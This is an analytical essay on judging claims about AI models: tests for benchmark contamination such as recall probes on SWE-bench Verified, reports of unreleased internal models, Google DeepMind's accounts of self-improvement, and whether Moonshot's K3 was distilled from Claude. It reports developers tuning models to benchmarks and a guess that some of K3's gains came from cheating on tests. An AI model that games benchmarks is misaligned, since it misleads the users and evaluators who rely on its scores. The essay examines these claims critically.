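Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI. If o3 had learned the answers to the problems OpenAI held, it should do better on those than on the withheld ones. Suppose a model solves 50 of 200 exposed problems (25 percent) and 7 of 50 withheld problems (14 percent). If exposure made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. A small withheld set can therefore reveal only heavy memorisation, and the comparison works only if the withheld problems are as hard as the exposed ones.

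It would also miss some kinds of use. A developer that holds a benchmark's problems can test every draft of its model on them and keep the one that scores best. This may also raise the score on the withheld problems, because they are of the same kind. It doesn't break a promise not to train on the problems, so a denial that covers only training wouldn't rule it out.

### Testing for training on benchmark questions

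Most benchmarks have no withheld questions, so investigators look for other signs of contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. They can write new questions of the same type and see whether the model's score falls. A lower score alone is weak evidence because the new questions may be harder, so investigators also need to test rivals' models. The scores below are invented.

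| | Old questions | Fresh questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Rival A | 76 | 71 | 5 |
| Rival B | 74 | 69 | 5 |

The suspect's score falls 7 points further than its rivals' scores. With 500 questions in each set and unrelated errors, the standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The subtraction also removes the effect of any contamination that all three share. If both rivals had also trained on the old questions, that would explain part of their 5-point falls, and the comparison would show only that the suspect had gained more.

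The investigator can avoid some of the uncertainty about difficulty by rewriting the old questions, changing the names, numbers or wording but keeping the method of solution. A model that memorised the answer to a problem about 12 trains will tend to repeat it when the problem has 17 trains, while a model that learned the method will adjust its answer. But a developer can train its model on thousands of rewritten versions of a benchmark's questions, and the model would then handle the investigator's version too. A developer that tuned its model this thoroughly is therefore more likely to pass the test than one whose web data happened to include the questions.

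An investigator can also check whether a model recites a question or its official solution word for word. A long exact match is the strongest evidence that the text was in the training data, because chance almost never produces one. But it can't show whether the developer collected the benchmark on purpose or failed to remove it from a large crawl of the web. A model that fails to recite the text may still have benefited from it, since training can make the right answer more probable without making the whole passage recoverable.

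### Contamination across rivals in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a case in which an investigator ran the recall test on several developers' models. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 public programming projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug, and the model passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create.

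OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the official solution to each task and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original repair word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, returned details of the description and the repair.

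The results for the other two models show that the exposure was common, so they give no reason to single out any of the three companies. Someone who had tested only Gemini could have published an impressive case against Google. The results also don't show that any company trained on the benchmark itself, because the bugs and repairs were already public in the projects' own records. Even the identifier that Gemini recognised combines the project's name with the number of the original code change.

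OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model is unlikely to pass such a test unless it already knows the original repair, so these flaws accidentally made the tests useful for detecting contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. A human expert on that software might have remembered the same thing, so this is evidence of prior knowledge rather than of cheating.

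Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, so exposure to the answers could in principle explain differences as large as six months of progress. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which had fewer and milder cases on the same recall test. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

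Insiders sometimes allege tuning when no outside test has detected it. According to 鲍's Chinese summary, *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, Bloomberg reported that two people familiar with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship model, thought it was over-optimised for benchmarks. Some staff found its coding disappointing in daily use. Google called claims of weak coding inaccurate, and another employee said there was broad agreement inside the company that the model was among the best.

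The two insiders apparently inferred tuning from the gap between scores and experience, which a customer could also observe. Testimony from an employee who had seen benchmark questions in the training data would be much stronger evidence. High scores from an independent tester don't rule out tuning. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on the firm's combined index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but a model tuned to familiar benchmarks will do well on them whoever runs the test.

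### Three claims about unreleased models

"They have something much better inside" may be the most common explanation for a developer's sudden progress. This explanation combines three claims: that a stronger unreleased model exists, that it helped to train or build the released one, and that this help sped up progress.

The existence of an unreleased model is the easiest fact to establish and the least informative. Every released model was unreleased for a while, so nearly all large developers have an unreleased one at any given time. Some have said so. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a company report about a model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that Anthropic had no plans to release. But an unreleased model isn't always a stronger one. Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro because it missed internal targets,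 according to the same Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

On 24 November 2026, Axios published the broadest account so far, "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release". It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. According to the summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, they claim that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones.

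There are good reasons to believe that these models exist. So many sources at two competing companies are unlikely to have invented the same situation, and some of the models' work can be checked. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes both companies' replies, which concern how to handle such models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which would be an odd answer if the company had no such model. The sources' fears might lead them to exaggerate the size of the gap, but are unlikely to have led them to imagine the models.

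Their accounts offer much less support for the second claim. They describe what the unreleased models can do and whether anyone can control them, and a dangerous model might have contributed nothing to the one customers use. Anthropic's statement about Model 2 is more useful because it mentions heavy internal use for coding, agentic work and data generation. But that data might go into a future Claude, a test or a project that fails.

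Other developers have made the second claim about themselves. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) states that OpenAI's latest model at the time had helped to train itself. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna, which means it carried out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Moonshot has also stated that an early K3 tuned its low-level chip programs. Such statements mean little unless the developer names the task, because "helped to train" can mean anything from fixing bugs to writing most of the training data.

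Outsiders can rarely check these statements with the tests used for distillation, because those tests need the teacher or a good sample of its text. If Anthropic trained a public Claude on Model 2's answers, an investigator who can't query Model 2 has nothing to compare the public model with. Resemblance to older Claude models wouldn't help, since one would expect it either way. The evidence for the second claim therefore comes almost entirely from the developer and its staff.

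A jump in performance is only weak evidence that a developer had substantial help from an internal model. Argon scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index than Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash line, which had come out more than seven months earlier, but only 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The larger gain is partly due to Google skipping a release when it dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro. More computing power can also produce a jump. If 60 percent of developers with substantial help from an internal model make a jump, and 40 percent of those without such help do too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

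### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind has published more about the third claim than most developers have, but its accounts differ. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. At the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors, were behind the faster pace and better performance of its models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

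*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises, in Russian, the measurements behind the October finding. Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 percent of its production code, and the share of code changes handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. An internal index based on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, a difference the company did not consider statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

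A rise from 0.091 to 0.118 is an increase of about 30 percent. "Not significant" means that the rise could be due to chance, so the result is consistent with either no acceleration or a fairly large one. The code figures don't settle how much research sped up, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The whole project then takes 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775 of the original time, so research goes about 29 percent faster. AI could have sped up Google's research by that much without causing a statistically significant rise in the index.

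Kavukcuoglu's account is less specific. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he did not explain how Google applies the method. He attributed much of the improvement to investments and decisions Google DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and denied any sudden change. His account is therefore closer to the October report than the headlines suggest. He was also discussing four models, one of which, Neon, came out only in November, so AI may have contributed more to the later models than to Argon.

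Timing can't explain the whole difference, though. The week the report's findings became news, Google published a video discussion of Argon in which its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next version. He cited the earlier Flash models as evidence. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google had made a similar claim in September, when it announced that long-running agent loops had "further accelerated" Gemini 3.8 Flash by evaluating and refining the underlying models.

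Google had an incentive to give each account. In a safety report, evidence of rapid self-improvement would have made it harder for Google to rate the risk as low. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* also found that the report switched between older models for comparison in ways that favoured Argon. In a newspaper interview, self-improvement makes a company look like a leader, and Alphabet, Google's parent, had to justify plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026. I would give the October finding more weight because it comes with measurements that could have shown acceleration and a method that others can criticise. It supports only "no acceleration detected", which is weaker than "no acceleration".

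The accounts agree on the second claim, that Google's models helped to build their successors. Google is in a good position to know this, since it can see who wrote the code and which model produced the data. Its staff have the same difficulty as everyone else with the third claim, because they never saw how fast Gemini would have improved without the help. An honest and complete account from inside a developer could settle whether it used an unreleased model and for which tasks. To learn how much progress it owed to that model, the developer would need an experiment, such as comparing teams that use the model with similar teams that don't.

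## How much the technique contributed

If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, how much those answers contributed to K3 depends on how good a model Moonshot would have built without them, which an investigator can only estimate.

### What distillation can do

An experiment showing that distillation can produce a gain of a certain size doesn't prove that it produced the gain in a particular model. Courts make the same distinction in cases about toxic chemicals, where proof that a chemical can cause a disease doesn't prove that it caused the plaintiff's illness.

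DeepSeek published an experiment of this kind with R1 in January 2025. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. It trained another copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the reinforcement learning copy solved about 47 percent of the problems, and the copy distilled from R1 solved about 73 percent.

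So distillation can help a small model a lot when its teacher is much stronger. But the experiment is a poor guide to K3, because K3 is nearly 90 times as large as that Qwen model and probably gains more from its own reinforcement learning.

The benefit also depends on when the answers enter training. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* places most of the benefit in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to reproduce collected answers, and in the training just before it. In these stages, a teacher's written reasoning can give the student a start on a skill it lacks, such as solving research-level physics problems. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes a frontier model's outputs as an efficient way to get reasoning started,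 especially if the developer adds them early.

The amounts of data in Anthropic's February accusation were large enough to help. Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, Moonshot's share would be 34 to 85 billion. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. But quantity is a crude measure of benefit, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes the student worse. Lambert also notes that the most useful teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one.

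### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the probability that a developer that used a technique and made a gain would not have made that gain otherwise. Under certain assumptions, it equals

(P(gain with use) − P(gain without use)) / P(gain with use)

Suppose 60 of every 100 developers that distil make a certain gain within a year, as do 40 of every 100 that don't. The probability of necessity is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or one third. A developer that distilled and made the gain would therefore have had a two-thirds chance of making it without distilling.

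The formula assumes, first, that developers that distil would have done as well without it as those that didn't distil. That is doubtful, because developers choose whether to distil. If those that distil are mostly stronger engineering teams, perhaps 50 of the 100 would have made the gain anyway, and the probability of necessity falls to 17 percent. If they are mostly weaker teams, perhaps only 30 would have, and the probability rises to 50 percent.

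The formula also assumes that the technique never prevents a gain, but a teacher model can make its student worse. Suppose distillation prevents the gain in 10 of the 40 models that would have made it otherwise. Then only 30 of the 60 successful models would have succeeded anyway, so the probability of necessity is 50 percent. If distillation prevents the gain in all 40, then all 60 successes depended on it, and the probability is 100 percent. The same success rates, 60 and 40 percent, are compatible with any probability of necessity from one third to 100 percent.

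| What would have happened to the 100 users without the technique | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| 40 gain, and the technique spoils none of them | 33% |
| 50 gain, and the technique spoils none of them | 17% |
| 30 gain, and the technique spoils none of them | 50% |
| 40 gain, and the technique spoils 10 of them | 50% |
| 40 gain, and the technique spoils all of them | 100% |

A technique's contribution is also harder to estimate when every developer can use it, because few may go without it. If 16 out of 20 developers distil, only four are left from which to estimate the success rate without distillation, and if all 20 do, there are none.

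"Without the technique" also needs a definition. If Moonshot had not used Fable, it could have used an older Claude model, and if it had lost Claude entirely, it could have used an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. Each substitute would have produced a different K3. Fable might have been unnecessary even if K3 needed a strong teacher of some kind.

### The argument from dates

Moonshot's defenders argue that it had no time to distil Fable. In SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026), Braden Hancock counts from 1 July and says that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Randy Xian made the same point for Moonshot.

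Fable was already publicly available from 9 to 12 June, before the June restrictions (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on 30 June and that users regained access on 1 July. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so it could have had Fable's answers for 37 days before the announcement, although the public could use Fable on fewer than 20 of them.

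Collecting the answers need not have taken long. Lambert says a typical dataset for supervised fine-tuning has around a million prompts. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, an average of 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected a million answers in four days. Anthropic's published findings don't suggest that Moonshot sent those requests to Fable, but the figures undermine the claim that nobody could gather enough data so quickly.

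A model of K3's size takes months to train, and most of the work had to be finished before 9 June. thezvi reports that K3's training data is said to end in early 2026. Fable's answers could not have shaped the early stages of training unless Moonshot had private access before the June release. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher model.

A late addition is still possible. Developers can adjust a model until shortly before release, and sometimes afterwards. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand describe DeepSeek updating a preview of its next model daily, and Lambert guesses that the model was still improving at the end of its reinforcement learning. Moonshot could have added a round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers in June or early July, or used Fable to choose among K3's own answers. Either might have improved K3 in a few areas, but Moonshot would have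 had little time to build on it.

None of this applies to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used throughout K3's development. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* reports that Ryan Greenblatt's tests pointed to data from an older Claude model, not Fable. Punto Informatico's *La Casa Bianca accusa Moonshot di aver copiato Claude Fable* also says Moonshot probably distilled models that came before Fable. thezvi disagrees and thinks much of the distillation was from Fable. The dates make that hard to believe, except for late additions, and considerably weaken the White House's accusation about Fable.

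#### When speed is evidence of copying

In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2019), a federal court in California treated a competitor's short development time as evidence of copying. According to the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, the self-driving car company WeRide alleged that its former chief executive and former head of hardware had taken its source code to a new competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed these independently in that time. The court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before trial, even though WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code.

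The position of AllRide's radar also supported the inference. Most competitors mounted theirs on the bumper or the rear-view mirror, but AllRide had mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did. According to the expert, WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

AllRide's demonstration within ten weeks was evidence of copying because the company was new, so it had either built what it showed in that time or taken it from somewhere else. If 50 percent of such companies could give the demonstration within ten weeks with stolen code, and 1 percent could without it, the demonstration would have a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of copying. Moonshot, by contrast, had been developing Kimi models for years before Fable existed, so it did not have to build K3 in the weeks after Fable's release.

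A company can also use copied code immediately, whereas a developer has to train a model on copied answers before it gains anything from them. The same short interval can therefore suggest that a company stole code but cast doubt on whether a developer distilled a model.

Nothing published about K3 is equivalent to the radar. An equivalent would have to be a choice that makes sense only for a model trained on Fable's answers, such as solving some task with a method that Fable introduced and older Claude models lacked.

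### The argument from trends

One can also estimate what Moonshot would have achieved by extending the trend from earlier models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. thezvi reports that K3's preliminary, unofficial score lay exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. That put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If K3 is only as good as the trend predicted, there is no unusual gain to attribute to Fable.

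This is a reasonable argument against a large, sudden benefit from Fable, but not against a benefit from distillation in general, because the models that make up the trend may have been distilled too. The American agencies date the extraction of data from American models to 2024.

Suppose Chinese models gain 10 points every six months, and 3 of those points come from distillation. A new model that benefits from distillation as much as its predecessors did will gain 10 points and land on the trend line. Without distillation, it would have landed 3 points below the line, so using the line as the counterfactual would wrongly suggest that distillation contributed nothing. The distance from the line measures only how much the benefit of distillation has changed, and only if the other causes of progress have stayed the same.

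The other causes changed for K3. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* summarises an argument from Moonshot's technical report that open models had recently improved mainly through reinforcement learning, while their size stayed near one trillion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and one might have expected an increase that large to put it above the line. It may have stayed on the line because reinforcement learning was producing smaller gains, as Moonshot feared, or because distillation was producing smaller gains. The index doesn't show which explanation is right.

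#### The lag behind the leading models

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured the gap in months instead of points. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. On 70 tests of specific hacking skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. On long tasks that combine many skills into a complete attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier.

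These figures cover only cybersecurity, and the institute published them before it had tested K3. They also fit several explanations. A developer that distils would probably be some months behind, because it has to wait for its teacher model to appear and then needs time to train. So would a developer that studies the leaders' products and works out its own way to match them. The gap could have narrowed because of more distillation, more chips or better engineering.

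The institute and its American counterpart released their evaluation of K3 on 23 July. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), they found K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) says K3 is also well behind in mathematics, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. A user quoted by thezvi suggests that K3 is weaker at hacking because American models refuse many such requests, so a model distilled from them can't learn the skill.

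That explanation does not work for mathematics, which Claude has no reason to refuse. Moonshot may also have left hacking material out of K3's training data, or spent less effort on it. A better test would compare K3's weak areas with the requests that Fable refuses and older Claude models answer. Weakness in exactly those areas would favour Fable as the teacher.

#### Looking for a better baseline

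A baseline without distillation has to come from developers that did not distil, or from a change in which developers were able to. Suppose Anthropic shuts out some Chinese developers but not others. If the next models from the excluded developers gain 8 points and those from the rest gain 10, access to Claude added about 2 points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally and that the excluded developers did not switch to distilling another American model.

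Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation for good would be a temporary setback for the developers that rely on it. It expects independent companies, of which Moonshot is one, to suffer most, since large technology companies have valuable data of their own. If the prediction is right, distillation mainly saves developers time, and its measured benefit depends on when it is measured. Six months after losing access, a developer might score 5 points lower than it would have with distillation, but after eighteen months it might score the same.

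### What else changed in K3

K3's size is the most obvious alternative explanation for its gains. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. When K3 appeared, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters per token. According to Neurohive's summary, the technical report puts the number at 104 billion. People who judged K3 at launch by the lower estimate were assuming about half the computation it uses per token, which would lead them to attribute too much of its gains to distillation or clever engineering.

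Moonshot's claim that K3 trains 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 puts a rough limit on how much the data contributed. One of the architectural changes, Attention Residuals, lets each layer of the network choose which earlier layers to draw on. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched an ordinary one while using 20 percent less computing power, which is a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency (1/0.8). If the gains multiply and this one holds at K3's scale, a factor of 2 remains for the other architectural changes, the training methods and the data combined. Distillation is only one possible part of the data, but a factor of 2 is large enough that Claude could still have contributed substantially.

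Moonshot probably had more resources as well. Lambert and Brand think Chinese developers have much more computing power than they had for the previous generation of models, partly because they use restricted chips abroad and partly because China is making more of its own. These companies also need less computing power to serve customers, and they seem to have started buying training data from outside suppliers. Lambert and Brand are guessing at the size of each effect and admit the question of computing power is hard to answer.

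Some of the gain may not be real progress. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds K3 brittle in a way that suggests it was tuned to benchmarks. thezvi points out that Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, which often used more tokens than its competitors did in similar tests. If K3 is less capable than its scores suggest, there is less progress for any technique to explain.

### The dispute over K3's gains

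Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Lambert replied that distillation is not a crucial factor in what these developers achieve after the initial training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* says it is "far from being the primary driver" of their progress. Hancock doubts that distillation alone could have produced K3.

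These positions conflict less than they seem to. If distillation accounted for a quarter of K3's gains, Anthropic could call that a significant part, and its critics could still say distillation was not the main cause and couldn't explain K3 alone. The accusation that Moonshot stole its success and the reply that K3 is a real engineering achievement would then both be exaggerations.

Few people have offered a number. thezvi quotes a guess by the researcher Gavin Leech that 15 percent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from distilling Claude:

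- 3 percent from imitating Claude's outputs
- 5 percent from having frontier models grade data that Moonshot generated itself
- 7 percent from rejection sampling, in which K3 writes several answers, a frontier model picks the best, and K3 trains on those

Leech attributed larger shares to tuning for benchmarks (25 percent) and cheating on tests (20 percent). He was dividing up only K3's advantage on benchmarks, so the 15 percent does not mean that Claude supplied 15 percent of K3's overall ability.

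The breakdown is useful because it separates copying from grading. With rejection sampling, K3 learns from text it wrote itself, so Claude could have improved it considerably while leaving little trace in its style. Lambert considers this kind of help less valuable. He calls grading during reinforcement learning messy and says developers could not afford to use Fable for it.

Percentages like Leech's also assume that the causes add up, which they don't if one makes another more effective. Suppose a model scores 50 without distillation or reinforcement learning, 53 with only distillation, 52 with only reinforcement learning, and 60 with both, because distillation gives reinforcement learning something to improve. Removing distillation would lower the score by 8 points and removing reinforcement learning would lower it by 7, which together is 150 percent of the 10-point gain. A developer who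 says that most of its effort went into reinforcement learning and an accuser who says that most of the gain would have disappeared without distillation could both be telling the truth.

Lambert's best-known argument is that if distillation explained K3, everyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs, and nobody has. This shows that distillation is not sufficient, but a developer could still need it. In the example, distillation alone adds only 3 points, yet the model would lose 8 without it.

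Lambert's better argument against necessity is that developers now have many teachers to choose from. Open-weight models have become strong enough to start off reasoning in a new model, and they are easier to work with. If GLM-5.2 could have provided most of what Claude did, Moonshot did not need Claude, even if it needed some teacher. Lambert also argues that distillation matters less now because reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He builds open models and has an interest in defending them, but his account of the stages of training is specific enough for other developers to check. Anthropic has published nothing comparable to support "in significant part".

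On the public evidence, Fable probably contributed little or nothing to the K3 that Moonshot announced in July. Older Claude models could have contributed more, most plausibly in programming and other agentic tasks. Those tasks were among the main targets of the requests that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. There is no good evidence that the older models account for most of K3's gains.

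Moonshot could measure the contribution directly by training three copies of a smaller model with K3's architecture: one on the full dataset, one without Claude's answers, and one with an open-weight model's answers in their place. If the copies scored 61, 55 and 60 respectively, Claude's answers would be worth 6 points compared with having no teacher, but only 1 point compared with a teacher that anyone may use.

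## Combining the evidence and choosing a standard of proof

Neither Moonshot nor Anthropic has published a test that would settle whether K3 learned from Claude, so readers have to combine several weaker pieces of evidence. If the pieces are independent, they can do this with Bayes' rule by multiplying the likelihood ratios. The ratios below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

### Three pieces of evidence about K3

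The calculation needs a precise claim, which here is that Moonshot trained K3 on a collection of answers from at least one Claude model, however Moonshot got them. Training on Claude's text from an ordinary web crawl doesn't count.

Suppose the odds start even, at 1 to 1. K3's habit of calling itself Claude has a likelihood ratio of 3, its response to the opening words of Claude's reasoning has a ratio of 4, and Anthropic's account logs from February have a ratio of 5. Then

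1 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 60

so the odds are 60 to 1 in favour of the claim, a probability of 98 percent.

This multiplication assumes that, once we know whether the claim is true, no piece of evidence makes another more probable. The account logs probably meet that condition, because they come from Anthropic's servers and the other two pieces come from K3's answers. But those two, K3's name for itself and its response to Claude's reasoning, may well have the same cause.

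Suppose that of 100 models whose developers did not collect Claude's answers, 20 call themselves Claude and 15 respond to Claude's reasoning. If these traits were unrelated, about 3 models would have both. But web pages full of Claude's answers could give a model both traits, so suppose that 10 have both. Of 100 models whose developers did collect the answers, suppose that 60 have each trait and 40 have both. The ratios for the separate traits are those assumed above, 60/20 = 3 and 60/15 = 4. Multiplying them would give 12, but the ratio for both traits together is only 40/10 = 4. Once an investigator knows that a model calls itself Claude, its response to Claude's reasoning multiplies the ratio by only 4/3.

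Counting the two traces together as 4 gives odds of 4 × 5 = 20 to 1, or a probability of 95 percent. This correction lowers the probability by only three points, but it triples the odds that the claim is false.

A later study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), found another trace that may have the same cause. When asked to name a text's author, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all attributed almost everything K3 wrote to Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most texts from Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 to Moonshot, so K3 may write more like Claude than its predecessors did. Alternatively, Fable 5.2 may have learned the older Kimi models' style from its training data and attribute a newer model's text to the most similar model it learned about. That could also explain why it attributed most texts from Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to GPT.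 If all three traces result from Claude's text in K3's training data, whether that text was collected deliberately or came from the web, this one adds little evidence to the other two.

The calculation also leaves out evidence in Moonshot's favour, and multiplying only the incriminating ratios gives odds that are too high. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, K3 lacked some of Claude Sonnet's most distinctive habits, and telling it that it was Claude did not change its style. These results don't rule out distillation, but they are probably more likely if Moonshot never collected Claude's answers. A ratio of 0.5 for this evidence would halve the 20 to 1 odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent.

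### Which judgement matters most

The table starts from the corrected result of 20 to 1 and changes one judgement at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Odds of use | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| The two traces are independent (12 instead of 4) | 60 to 1 | 98% |
| The two traces together are worth only 2 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| The account logs are worth 10 | 40 to 1 | 98% |
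| The account logs are worth only 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| The starting probability is 80% | 80 to 1 | 99% |
| The starting probability is 20% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The starting probability is 5% | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Start at 20%, with the traces worth 2 and the logs worth 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The starting probability matters most because reasonable people disagree about it by the largest factor. Raising it from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the final odds by 16, while raising the likelihood ratio for the logs from 2 to 10 multiplies them by 5. The starting probability depends on the choice of reference class, which no test of K3 can settle.

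An investigator who starts from a base rate can count the same evidence twice. They might choose a base rate of 80 percent because Anthropic has accused most of the leading Chinese developers of using the technique, then multiply the odds by 5 because of Anthropic's logs on Moonshot. If those logs helped to produce the 80 percent, the investigator has counted them twice. They can avoid this by estimating the base rate from other developers and from evidence that does not come from Anthropic.

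In the last row, several cautious choices, none of them extreme, together reduce 95 percent to about 50 percent. Someone who reports a single figure such as 98 percent should therefore also publish the ratios behind it, so that readers can replace the ones they doubt.

### Why confidence does not carry over to narrower claims

The public argument is mostly about three narrower claims: that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable in particular, that this produced most of K3's gain, and that Moonshot did more of it than its rivals. The evidence supports a narrower claim only if we would be more likely to see that evidence if the claim were true than if only the broad claim were true.

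#### Fable in particular

All three pieces of evidence are about as probable if Moonshot used only older Claude models as they are if it used Fable, so their likelihood ratios for Fable in particular are close to 1. The dates of K3's training are evidence against the use of Fable.

Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that Moonshot used Fable if it trained K3 on Claude. The evidence raises the probability that it trained K3 on Claude from 50 to 95 percent, but raises the probability that it used Fable only from 7.5 percent (0.5 × 0.15) to about 14 percent (0.95 × 0.15).

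The direct support for this claim is the American government's statement. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agencies' advisory connects Fable with K3 and GPT-4o with the earlier Kimi K2, along with many other models. Yet when K2 misnamed itself, it nearly always called itself Claude. Either a wrong name is a poor guide to a model's main teacher, or the agencies' pairings are incomplete, and both possibilities are reasons not to infer the teacher from the name.

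#### Most of the gain

K3 could show traces of Claude whether Claude's answers made up a small or large part of its fine-tuning data. A larger part would probably leave stronger traces, so the ratio for a large contribution is only slightly above 1.

Anthropic says its own research found large improvements in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the accused developers collected. It gives no figures, and evidence that distillation can produce such improvements would not establish what it did for K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in their joint advisory, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

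Better evidence would come from what happens when developers lose access to American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November, cites an unnamed person who says safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If so, Z.ai was getting something from American models that it could not quickly replace. That wouldn't show that distillation had produced most of Z.ai's progress, let alone Moonshot's.

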